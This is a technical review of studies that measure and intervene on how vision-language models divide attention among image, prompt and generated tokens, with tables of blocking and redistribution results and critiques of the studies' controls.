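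Averaging over layers might have hidden opposite patterns, so Gupta and colleagues divided the layers of both 7-billion-parameter models into early, middle and late groups. All three groups gave the image more attention than usual at the fruit's name. The late layers, and sometimes the middle ones, had the sharpest peaks, while the early layers changed little. Opposite patterns between these broad groups are therefore unlikely, but single layers within a group could still have them. The check doesn't separate heads, so a peak of 0.06 could come from every head shifting by 0.06 or from a tenth of the heads shifting by 0.60.

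### Blocking attention at one step

To see whether the peaks matter, Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image at particular steps, in two ways. Lazy blocking stops only the token that produces the next word from attending to the image, so other tokens after the image can still collect information from it and pass it on. Total blocking stops every token after the image from attending to it.

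| Blocking of the image | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, in the words before it | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The figures are the percentages of fruits named correctly. Blocking the image at the fruit's name caused large drops in accuracy in all four models, while blocking it completely during the introductory words caused none. Blocking the image throughout the answer couldn't have revealed this difference.

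Total blocking did more damage than lazy blocking in both 7-billion-parameter models, as we would expect if other tokens carry some of the visual information. But it did less damage than lazy blocking in the smallest model. Gupta and colleagues explain that lazy blocking made this model more likely to deny that there was a fruit or to name something from the puzzle, such as "money", and both kinds of answer always count as wrong.

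Some of the remaining accuracy has causes other than leaked visual information. With total blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for about 62% of the pictures, which was correct for some of them. The Qwen models could recover because the block lasted only one step. They sometimes began by denying there was a fruit, then named it correctly once they could attend to the image again.

Gupta and colleagues applied total blocking to other categories in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without blocking, these models answered the puzzle in about 84% of cases. Blocking the instruction at the handoff reduced this to 0.2% and 1.2%, without harming the fruit answers. Blocking the model's earlier output throughout made LLaVA-OneVision repeat itself, and it gave a fruit answer in only 25.9% of cases. Blocking the opening marker harmed neither task, even though it receives a large share of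 the attention. Other template tokens may have taken over as sinks, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Strengthening attention at the right step

Gupta and colleagues then tried to improve answers by increasing attention. They used pictures with captions that misstate how two objects are placed, and asked the models to give the relation in the picture and the relation in the caption. Their method multiplies the weights on one category by a factor β and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the category's share is *S*, its share increases by a factor of:

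$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{(1-S) + \beta S}$$

One intervention increased attention to the image at the first token of the picture's relation and attention to the text at the first token of the caption's relation. For comparison, another increased attention to the image throughout the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers with both relations correct.

| Model | No change | More attention to the image throughout | More attention to the matching source at each relation |
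|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision gained the most. Before the change, it attended mainly to the caption even when describing the picture, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B already attended to the matching source.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The increase in attention applied throughout lasts much longer than the one applied at two steps, and it never favours the caption, so a fall in accuracy on the caption's relation is unsurprising. Increasing attention to the same categories at two unrelated steps would be a closer control.

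The formula for γ overstates the average increase whenever heads differ, because it treats the average share as if every head had it. For LLaVA-OneVision, β was 50 and the recorded share was 0.0756, so the formula gives a γ of about 10.6 and a new share of about 0.80, a larger change than the word "boost" suggests. But if half of the heads had a share of 0.150 and the rest 0.001, the same β would raise them to about 0.90 and 0.05. The new mean would be 0.47, an increase by a factor of only 6.3.

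### Falling attention and local peaks

In other work, Leng and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads as Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked through a mathematics problem. The image's share fell steadily throughout the answer, while the share of the model's own earlier output rose. An example that involved reading text in a picture showed the same trend throughout the layers. The published curves come from representative examples, so they don't establish how often or how fast attention to the image falls.

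Much of such a decline can occur without any change in the image's attention scores. Suppose the exponentials of a head's scores sum to 2 for the image and 8 for everything else in the prompt. The image's share is 2/10, or 20%. If the answer then adds tokens whose exponentials sum to 10, the softmax denominator doubles and the image's share falls to 2/20, or 10%, even though its scores are the same.

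The prompt now receives 50% of the attention, and the image still receives a fifth of that. If that fraction also fell, dilution within a head could not be the only cause. Other possible causes include lower scores for the image or, in an average over heads, differences between heads.

The image's share of attention can decline over the whole answer and still peak at particular words. Suppose the share falls from 0.20 to 0.10 over several hundred tokens for ordinary words, and is always 0.06 higher for words that name something in the picture. Near the end, such a word has a share of 0.16, which is lower than an ordinary word's at the beginning but clearly higher than its neighbours'. The decline would be visible in a smoothed curve and the peak in an average by word role.

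The two studies also differ in answer length. Gupta and colleagues limited Fruit-Math answers to 25 tokens. If attention were uniform, adding 25 tokens to a 640-token prompt would reduce the image's share by only about 4%, so dilution would be hard to see. In a long answer, subtracting one mean from all steps would not separate the decline from the peaks, and comparing each word with its neighbours would work better.

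Averaging attention across answers by step number can flatten its peaks. If ten answers each have a peak of 0.06 at a different step, the average curve has ten bumps of 0.006. Labeling tokens by role makes it possible to align the peaks before averaging.

Leng and colleagues treat the decline as a fault and add a learned term to the scores of image tokens. Their models improved by an average of 3 points over standard attention. But the added term also changes which parts of the image receive attention, so the improvement doesn't show that the decline caused the errors.

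### Which averages to undo first

Fast implementations of attention don't store the full attention matrix, so collecting weights requires a slower mode. It makes sense to run that mode once and save the category shares before averaging anything. For 32 layers of 32 heads, four categories and 100 generated tokens, the shares come to 409,600 numbers, or less than a megabyte at two bytes each. When time is short, the following order puts the quickest and most informative splits first.

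1. **Attending tokens.** Separate the image tokens from the text tokens that follow them. This takes only the labels already needed for the attended tokens, and it prevents 576 image tokens from outvoting the question.
2. **Layers.** Four categories in 32 layers give 128 numbers per attending token, few enough to plot as four lines.
3. **Heads.** Compute the standard deviation and the highest share in each layer, then plot individual heads where either is large. In a layer where all the heads have similar shares, the mean is adequate.
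4. **Steps in the answer.** Plot shares by step for a few answers, and label the tokens by role if peaks appear. For answers of hundreds of tokens, do this before separating heads, because dilution alone could produce a large change.
5. **Regions of the image.** Measure attention to the relevant objects for the heads that attend most to the image. This comes last because it needs a box or outline for every object.

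Individual inputs need checking at every stage. Plotting a handful of prompts separately is usually enough to show whether an average combines two different patterns.

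## Testing whether a category's attention affects the output

Splitting attention by head, layer and token shows where it goes, but not whether the output depends on it. A category can receive a large share and contribute little because its value vectors are short, as they often are for attention sinks, or because other tokens carry the same information. A category with a small share can still be essential, because its information may already have reached the attending token through other tokens.

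Suppose the question tokens give 0.60 of their attention to the image in an earlier layer, and the last token of the prompt gives 0.50 of its attention to the question and 0.02 to the image in a late layer. The image's indirect share, through the question tokens, is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which is 15 times its direct share. This is only a rough estimate because it ignores value vectors, but a profile of the late layer would show only the direct share of 0.02.

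### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with a single attention layer before the output. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For many inputs, they could also shuffle the weights, or construct very different ones, with almost no change in the prediction. They reasoned that no single set of weights can be the reason for a prediction if many different sets lead to it.

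Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights constructed afterwards for one input may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. When they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, those weights could not diverge as far from the originals as the constructed ones had. On some tasks, uniform weights worked as well as learned ones, so those tasks couldn't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

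Both arguments apply to category shares. Many different sets of weights add up to the same shares, so a share determines the output even less than the full weights do. A share can still describe how a trained model works, but showing this requires an intervention on a task that the model can't do without the category. The intervention needs a control because the altered attention may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

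### Gradient-weighted saliency

Saliency is the weakest of the three tests, because it only estimates the effect of removing a weight. One backward pass, the computation used in training, gives the gradient of the loss for every attention weight. The weight multiplied by its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, sum this product over the heads of a layer and take the absolute value:

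$$I_{ij} = \left|\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha^{h}_{ij}}\right|$$

They computed the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of questions about pictures. For each category, they added up the scores over all attending tokens and divided by the number of attended tokens. The input had 35 system tokens, 576 image tokens and 135 instruction tokens. The average image token scored 0.03% as much as the average instruction token. Chen and colleagues' 0.21% also compares average tokens. The ratio between the categories' total scores is still only 0.03% × 576/135, or about 0.13%.

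Such a low score doesn't show that the model could do without the picture. Visual information that the question tokens have already collected counts toward the last token's attention to the question. The gradient can also be close to zero when the model is confident, even if removing the whole category would change the answer. Finally, opposite effects cancel across heads but not across pairs of tokens. Two heads with products of +0.4 and −0.4 for the same pair of tokens count as 0, while two pairs of tokens with those products count as 0.8.

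A category may also score high because it receives a lot of attention, since the attention weight is a factor in the score. The best control is a random set of tokens with the same total attention. Reporting the gradient by itself also helps, as Clark and colleagues did for BERT's separators.

Yin and colleagues used the same scores to compare two routes for visual information. The route from image tokens to instruction tokens dominated in layers 1 to 3, and the route between image tokens dominated in layers 8 to 16. Their printed formula for the first route has instruction tokens as the source and image tokens as the receivers. A causal mask would make that sum zero, so the indices are probably reversed.

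### Blocking a category

Researchers can test whether attention to a category affects the output by blocking that attention and measuring how the output changes. They choose the category, which tokens can no longer attend to it, and the range of layers where the block applies. Setting the category's scores to minus infinity before the softmax renormalizes the other weights, while setting its weights to zero after the softmax leaves the others unchanged. In the 640-token example, blocking the image before the softmax raises the system prompt's share from 0.60 to 0.79 and the instruction's from 0.16 to 0.21. Zeroing the image's weights after the softmax doesn't change either share, so the total falls to 0.76.

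For one attending token in one head, and as long as the effect is small, blocking category *C* before the softmax changes the loss by approximately:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{S_C}{1-S_C}\,(\bar g - \bar g_C)$$

Here $\bar g_C$ is the average gradient over the category's tokens, weighted by their attention, and $\bar g$ is the same average over all tokens. A category with a large share has no effect if $\bar g_C$ equals $\bar g$, and a category with a share of 0.03 can matter if $\bar g_C$ is far from $\bar g$. Without renormalization, the change is $-S_C\,\bar g_C$, so the two methods can give different results for the same category.

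The control should block attention to random tokens that receive as much total attention as the category does, from the same attending tokens and in the same layers. It should renormalize the remaining weights only if the main test does. If accuracy falls as much in the control, the drop came from the disturbance of blocking attention, not from losing the category's information. Matching the number of tokens isn't enough, because 24 random image tokens may receive far less attention than 24 instruction tokens.

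Blocking can also understate a category's influence when information from that category still reaches the output through unblocked tokens. This happened when Gupta and colleagues blocked only the token that produced the next word.

### The route from image to answer

If we block one connection at a time, this leakage can provide evidence about the route information takes. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues did this in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* with about 5,500 questions from GQA, using only those that each model answered correctly. They blocked each connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative fall in the probability of the original answer, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.32 is a 60% fall. The table shows their main results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

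| Attending tokens | Blocked tokens | Layers with the main effect | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Image | First few | About 60% on average |
| Question | Image | Around layer 10 | About 21% in four of six question types, less in the others |
| Last token | Question | Middle | Up to about 30% |
| Last token | Image | None clear | Negligible in most question types |
| Last token | Itself | None clear | Negligible |

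The image therefore affects the answer mainly through the question tokens. Zhang and colleagues then separated patches containing objects relevant to the question from all other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early fall, and blocking the object patches caused most of the fall around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information about the whole scene and then about the relevant details. Three other LLaVA models gave similar results.

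The evidence is stronger for the second step than for the first. The other patches usually far outnumber the relevant ones, so blocking them at the first step may remove much more attention, and the study has no control that removes an equal amount. At the second step, blocking fewer tokens did more damage, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. The location of each step is approximate because a fall recorded at one layer could come from any of the nine layers that were blocked.

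Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) found a similar route in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. When they asked it to describe 80 photographs, the text of the request made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from generated tokens, although "describe the image" contains no information about any particular picture. The study divides tokens into only image, request and generated text, so the request's share may include attention to a sink among the template tokens.

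To find out what the request tokens contributed, Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention to the image and compared the new descriptions with the originals. They had a language model list the objects in both and scored the overlap with F1, which is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common. Even descriptions that were barely affected scored about 0.8, because the language model was inconsistent about what counts as an object.

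When generated tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer, F1 was 0.4. The descriptions still named prominent objects but lost details, such as a bagel under a pigeon. The remaining visual information had to come through the request tokens. When the request tokens couldn't attend to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though generated tokens could still attend to it.

The zero doesn't necessarily mean that the request tokens held all the information the model needed. In the published examples, the model apologized or claimed it couldn't see pictures. Request tokens without visual content may have led it to respond as if there were no image, so it never tried to describe one.

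Attention to the image mattered mostly in the middle layers. When the model could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, whichever tokens were blocked in the other layers. Blocking attention to the image only after layer 40 made little difference. The middle layers also located objects best. In up to 73% of cases, attention from an object's name peaked on the object or within one token of it.

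Kaduri and colleagues also tested how useful the stored information was. After the model had processed "describe the image", they asked it yes/no questions while keeping only some of the original tokens. It answered about 61% correctly with the request tokens alone, 62% with the 2% of image tokens that received the most attention, 77% with both, and 85% with the full input. Chance is 50%, so neither set helped much alone, and the request tokens supplement the image tokens rather than replace them.

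### Whether the early layers use the picture

The studies disagree about the early layers. Yin and colleagues blocked the instruction tokens' attention to the image in either the first or last five layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking it in the first five changed the answers far more than blocking it in the last five, while blocking random tokens' attention to the image had little effect. They conclude that most visual information enters the instruction tokens in the first five layers.

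Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, argue that early layers need image tokens mainly as a place to put attention. To test this, they gave all of the text tokens' attention to the image to a single image token, chosen at random. For each attending text token, the weight on token *k* became the image's whole share:

$$\alpha'_{ik} = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{ij}$$

The other 575 image tokens got zero attention, so they could no longer contribute, but the total attention to the image stayed the same. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA.

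| Layers changed | Unmodified | Image blocked | All image attention on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 61.95 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 61.95 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 61.95 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the early layers, moving the attention to one token restored nearly all of the performance lost to blocking. In the middle layers, it reduced performance further, so the loss there was due to missing visual information. Repeating the first test with other image tokens gave scores between 61.55 and 61.83.

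Yin and colleagues' control can't rule out this explanation. It blocks the image for random tokens, while the instruction tokens keep their usual attention. A suitable control would take an equal amount of attention from the instruction tokens. The same objection applies to the 60% fall in the first layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, although that study measured probabilities instead of accuracy.

Still, the early layers may depend on the picture. The image encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the one remaining token, which now receives the attention that previously went to all 576, may summarize much of the scene. Putting the attention on a token from an unrelated picture would be a stricter test. Other benchmarks also show some loss. Another comparison over layers 1 to 7 had the same GQA score as the one-token version, 61.5, but the MME score fell from 1,508 to 1,411.

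Fan and colleagues also argue more broadly against using attention weights to measure importance. In the early layers, the same image tokens received the most attention regardless of the question. Blocking the top 10% of them in layers 1 and 2 left GQA accuracy at 62.0. Blocking the other 90% lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two LLaVA models only from 72.6 to 71.5.

Their results for layers 9 to 15 limit this criticism. Blocking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention lowered GQA accuracy to 54.09, while blocking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93. Attention weights therefore identify important image tokens in the middle layers, though imperfectly. When the researchers kept only ten image tokens, the model scored 61.3 on GQA and 31.9 on MM-Vet, a test with longer answers, if they chose the tokens by their effect on the attention output, and 60.3 and 25.4 if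 they chose them by the last token's attention.

The image also becomes unnecessary near the end of the model. Removing it from layer 26 onwards left GQA accuracy at 61.91, while removing it from layer 20 onwards lowered accuracy to 59.13. Skipping image processing in layer 20 alone lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Testing layers one at a time would therefore have missed most of the loss, because later layers could still use the image.

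### A late return to the image

*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models use the image again just before answering. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, setting the image tokens' vectors to zero at one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this at a few of the first twenty layers, then became stable as they moved to later layers. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, it fell again at a late layer, such as layer 29. The two Qwen models did not show this second drop.

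Attention maps are consistent with this result. Song and colleagues compared each layer's distribution of attention over the image with the distribution in the last layer. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, the difference shrank with depth, then grew again at layer 29. In 1,000 hand-marked examples from TextVQA, attention to the relevant part of the image rose with depth, but attention to certain irrelevant parts stayed high throughout.

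Setting a token's vector to zero doesn't block attention to it. In a model such as LLaVA-1.5, a zero vector produces a zero key and a zero value, so all 576 image tokens get a score of 0 and can still receive attention, perhaps more than before if their usual scores were negative. The late drop may therefore reflect sensitivity to these artificial tokens rather than a need for visual information.

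Blocking attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B gives little support for a late return. When Fan and colleagues blocked attention to the image in layers 27 to 32, which include layer 29, GQA accuracy fell from 62.0 to 61.8 and the TextVQA score from 58.2 to 58.1. Song and colleagues also used GQA and TextVQA, so the difference in findings probably comes from the method rather than the questions.

### One token that stands for the picture

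The category "image" can miss the picture's content altogether when another token carries it. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to read and generate both text and pictures. Blocking attention to the one marker token that closes each picture reduced captioning performance more than blocking attention to all the image tokens.

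The marker comes after the picture, so it can collect information from every image token and pass it to the text. Blocking only the image tokens does not stop this. In LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, which build on existing language models, visual information reaches the text through many image tokens.

Serra and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of animals to measure how the text's attention was divided among the tokens of each picture and its marker. In Chameleon-7B, the marker received 40% to 50% of this attention in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the model. The last image token received between 66% and 86% in the middle and final layers.

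To see which tokens held information about the animal, the researchers checked whether pictures of the same species had similar vectors. For each picture, they found the 30 others with the closest vectors and calculated the proportion that showed the same species. In Chameleon, the proportion exceeded 0.4 for the marker but was close to zero for the last image token, despite that token's large share of attention. In LLaVA, it was over 0.4 for ordinary image tokens and less than 0.1 for the marker in later layers.

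In Chameleon, the image's attention share is therefore a poor measure of how much visual information the text receives. If the marker counts as a template token, the image category has a large share but excludes the most important token. If the marker counts as part of the image, it accounts for much of the category's effect, while another token with almost no visual content accounts for much of the category's share. The marker and any image token with an unusually large share should have their own categories.

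A milder version of the problem affects any model whose question tokens take in visual information. A token's category describes where it came from, which is a good guide to its content only in the first layer.

### Moving attention away from the system prompt

In redistribution, the researcher chooses which category loses attention and which gains it, so the method can test claims about the balance between categories. As a control, the researcher moves the same amount of attention from or to random tokens. Chan and colleagues used redistribution to study why vision-language models so often answer "yes" regardless of the question. They suggest that unnecessary attention to the system prompt takes attention from both the image and the question, whereas many researchers blame too little attention to the image alone.

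They changed layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, setting the system prompt's share to zero and dividing it between the image and the text in proportion to their existing shares:

$$S'_r = S_r + S_{\text{sys}}\,\frac{S_r}{S_{\text{image}}+S_{\text{text}}}$$

If the system prompt has 0.60 of the attention, the image 0.24 and the text 0.16, removing the system prompt's share and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives 0, 0.60 and 0.40. Within one head, this is the same as blocking the system prompt before the softmax. But Chan and colleagues define the shares as totals over heads, so they may have applied the same scaling factor to every head.

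They used six benchmarks of paired prompts, in which a small change to the picture or question changes the correct answer from yes to no. Besides the proportional version, they tried removing the system prompt's attention without renormalizing, and moving all of it to the image or to the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Removal only | To image and text | To image only | To text only |
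|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 83.7 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 | 58.0 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Winoground | 53.4 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
| MME | 79.0 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 61.3 |

Removing the system prompt's contribution made little difference on its own, so these layers can do without it. Redistributing the attention it received improved scores on five benchmarks, and moving all of it to the text usually worked best. This is evidence against the view that only the image gets too little attention. Methods that only increase attention to the image did worse on the same five benchmarks. For instance, doubling that attention in selected heads raised HallusionBench accuracy by only 0.3 points.

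Moving attention from the text to the image also had less effect than moving it from the system prompt, but this comparison is less fair because the system prompt usually has far more attention to move. Moving equal amounts from each would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the amount.

The gain may also come from larger attention outputs. If the system prompt's value vectors contribute almost nothing, dividing the other weights by 0.40 makes the attention output 2.5 times as long without changing its direction. Multiplying the unmodified output by 2.5 would then do the same. The advantage of moving attention to the text suggests that where the attention goes also matters, but a control that only lengthens the output would show how much.

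### The MME exception

Chan and colleagues attribute the fall on MME to the kind of questions it contains. Its questions are about artworks, landmarks and scenes, for which a coarse impression may be enough, while the other benchmarks depend on small details. They propose that late attention to the system prompt encourages coarse representations. In support, they found that redistribution lowered the cosine similarity between image and text vectors from about 0.14 to 0.09 on most datasets.

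The published yes-rates suggest a simpler explanation. Accuracy and the yes-rate together show how often the model said yes to true statements and how often it said yes to false ones. These two rates are enough to calculate *d′*, which measures how well the model tells true statements from false ones, whatever its general tendency to say yes. A *d′* of 0 means it can't tell them apart. The calculation assumes that every answer was yes or no, and that the model's evidence for true and for false statements follows two normal curves of equal width.

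| Benchmark | Prompts where yes is correct | Yes-rate, unmodified | Yes-rate, redistributed | *d′*, unmodified | *d′*, redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34% | 45% | 33% | 2.21 | 2.30 |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% | 67% | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% | 86% | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% | 75% | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| MME | 50% | 42% | 29% | 1.67 | 1.59 |

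Redistribution makes the model answer "yes" less often on all six benchmarks but hardly improves *d′* on any of them. It raises accuracy where the model answered "yes" too often and lowers it on MME, where the model already answered "yes" too rarely. Redistribution seems to raise the threshold for answering "yes", and there is little sign that the model extracts more detail from the images. Moving all the attention to the text raises *d′* on HallusionBench to 0.34, so that version may also improve the answers a little.

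Two further results fit this explanation. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, redistribution raised accuracy from 82.2% to 85.1% in the part where the model had said yes 58% of the time, but lowered it from 90.4% to 88.7% in the part where it had said yes 50% of the time. On NaturalBench, the share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 21.6% to 34.6% for yes/no questions, but only from 39.5% to 41.5% for questions with answers A and B.

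### Other layers and models

The effect is specific to late layers. Redistributing attention in layers 1 to 16 reduced accuracy whichever category it came from, and doing so in layers 17 to 24 did not consistently improve accuracy. Moving 10% to 30% of a category's attention in all layers at once usually reduced accuracy.

The effect also varies between models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved on the same five benchmarks, but its MME accuracy fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. A score so far below chance on balanced yes/no questions suggests that many of its answers were neither yes nor no. In Qwen2-VL-7B, no benchmark score changed by more than 0.5%.

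The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B are harder to interpret. Dividing the attention between image and text raised HallusionBench accuracy only from 50.9% to 51.3%, while moving all of it to the image raised accuracy to 61.3% and moving all of it to the text raised it to 61.0%. Since both full transfers helped, one would expect a mixture of them to help as well. Chan and colleagues don't explain why it helped so little, and in a caption they describe both full transfers as worse than no intervention, although both scored higher.

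### Claims that have survived intervention

The table sets common conclusions from attention shares against the results of changing the attention. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA models.

| Claim based on shares | Result of intervention |
|---|---|
| Late layers hardly need the image | Supported: blocking it there costs little accuracy |
| The image stops mattering once its share falls | Rejected: blocking it in the middle layers does lasting damage |
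| High attention to the image in early layers shows that the text is absorbing visual information | Disputed: one image token can replace the other 575 with little loss on GQA |
| Middle-layer attention picks out the relevant parts of the picture | Supported: blocking the most-attended tokens does far more damage than blocking the least-attended |
| Tokens with a large share carry important content | Rejected as a general rule: Chameleon's last image token is a counterexample |
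| Late attention to the system prompt is mostly idle | Supported in LLaVA-1.5-7B for yes/no questions: removing it barely changes accuracy |
| Models say yes too often because they give the image too little attention | Weakly supported: moving attention to the image helps, but moving it to the text usually helps more |

Claims about particular layers and tokens have held up better in tests than claims about a category's overall share of attention. In LLaVA-1.5, the image receives a low share of attention in both the middle and late layers, but only the middle layers depend heavily on it.
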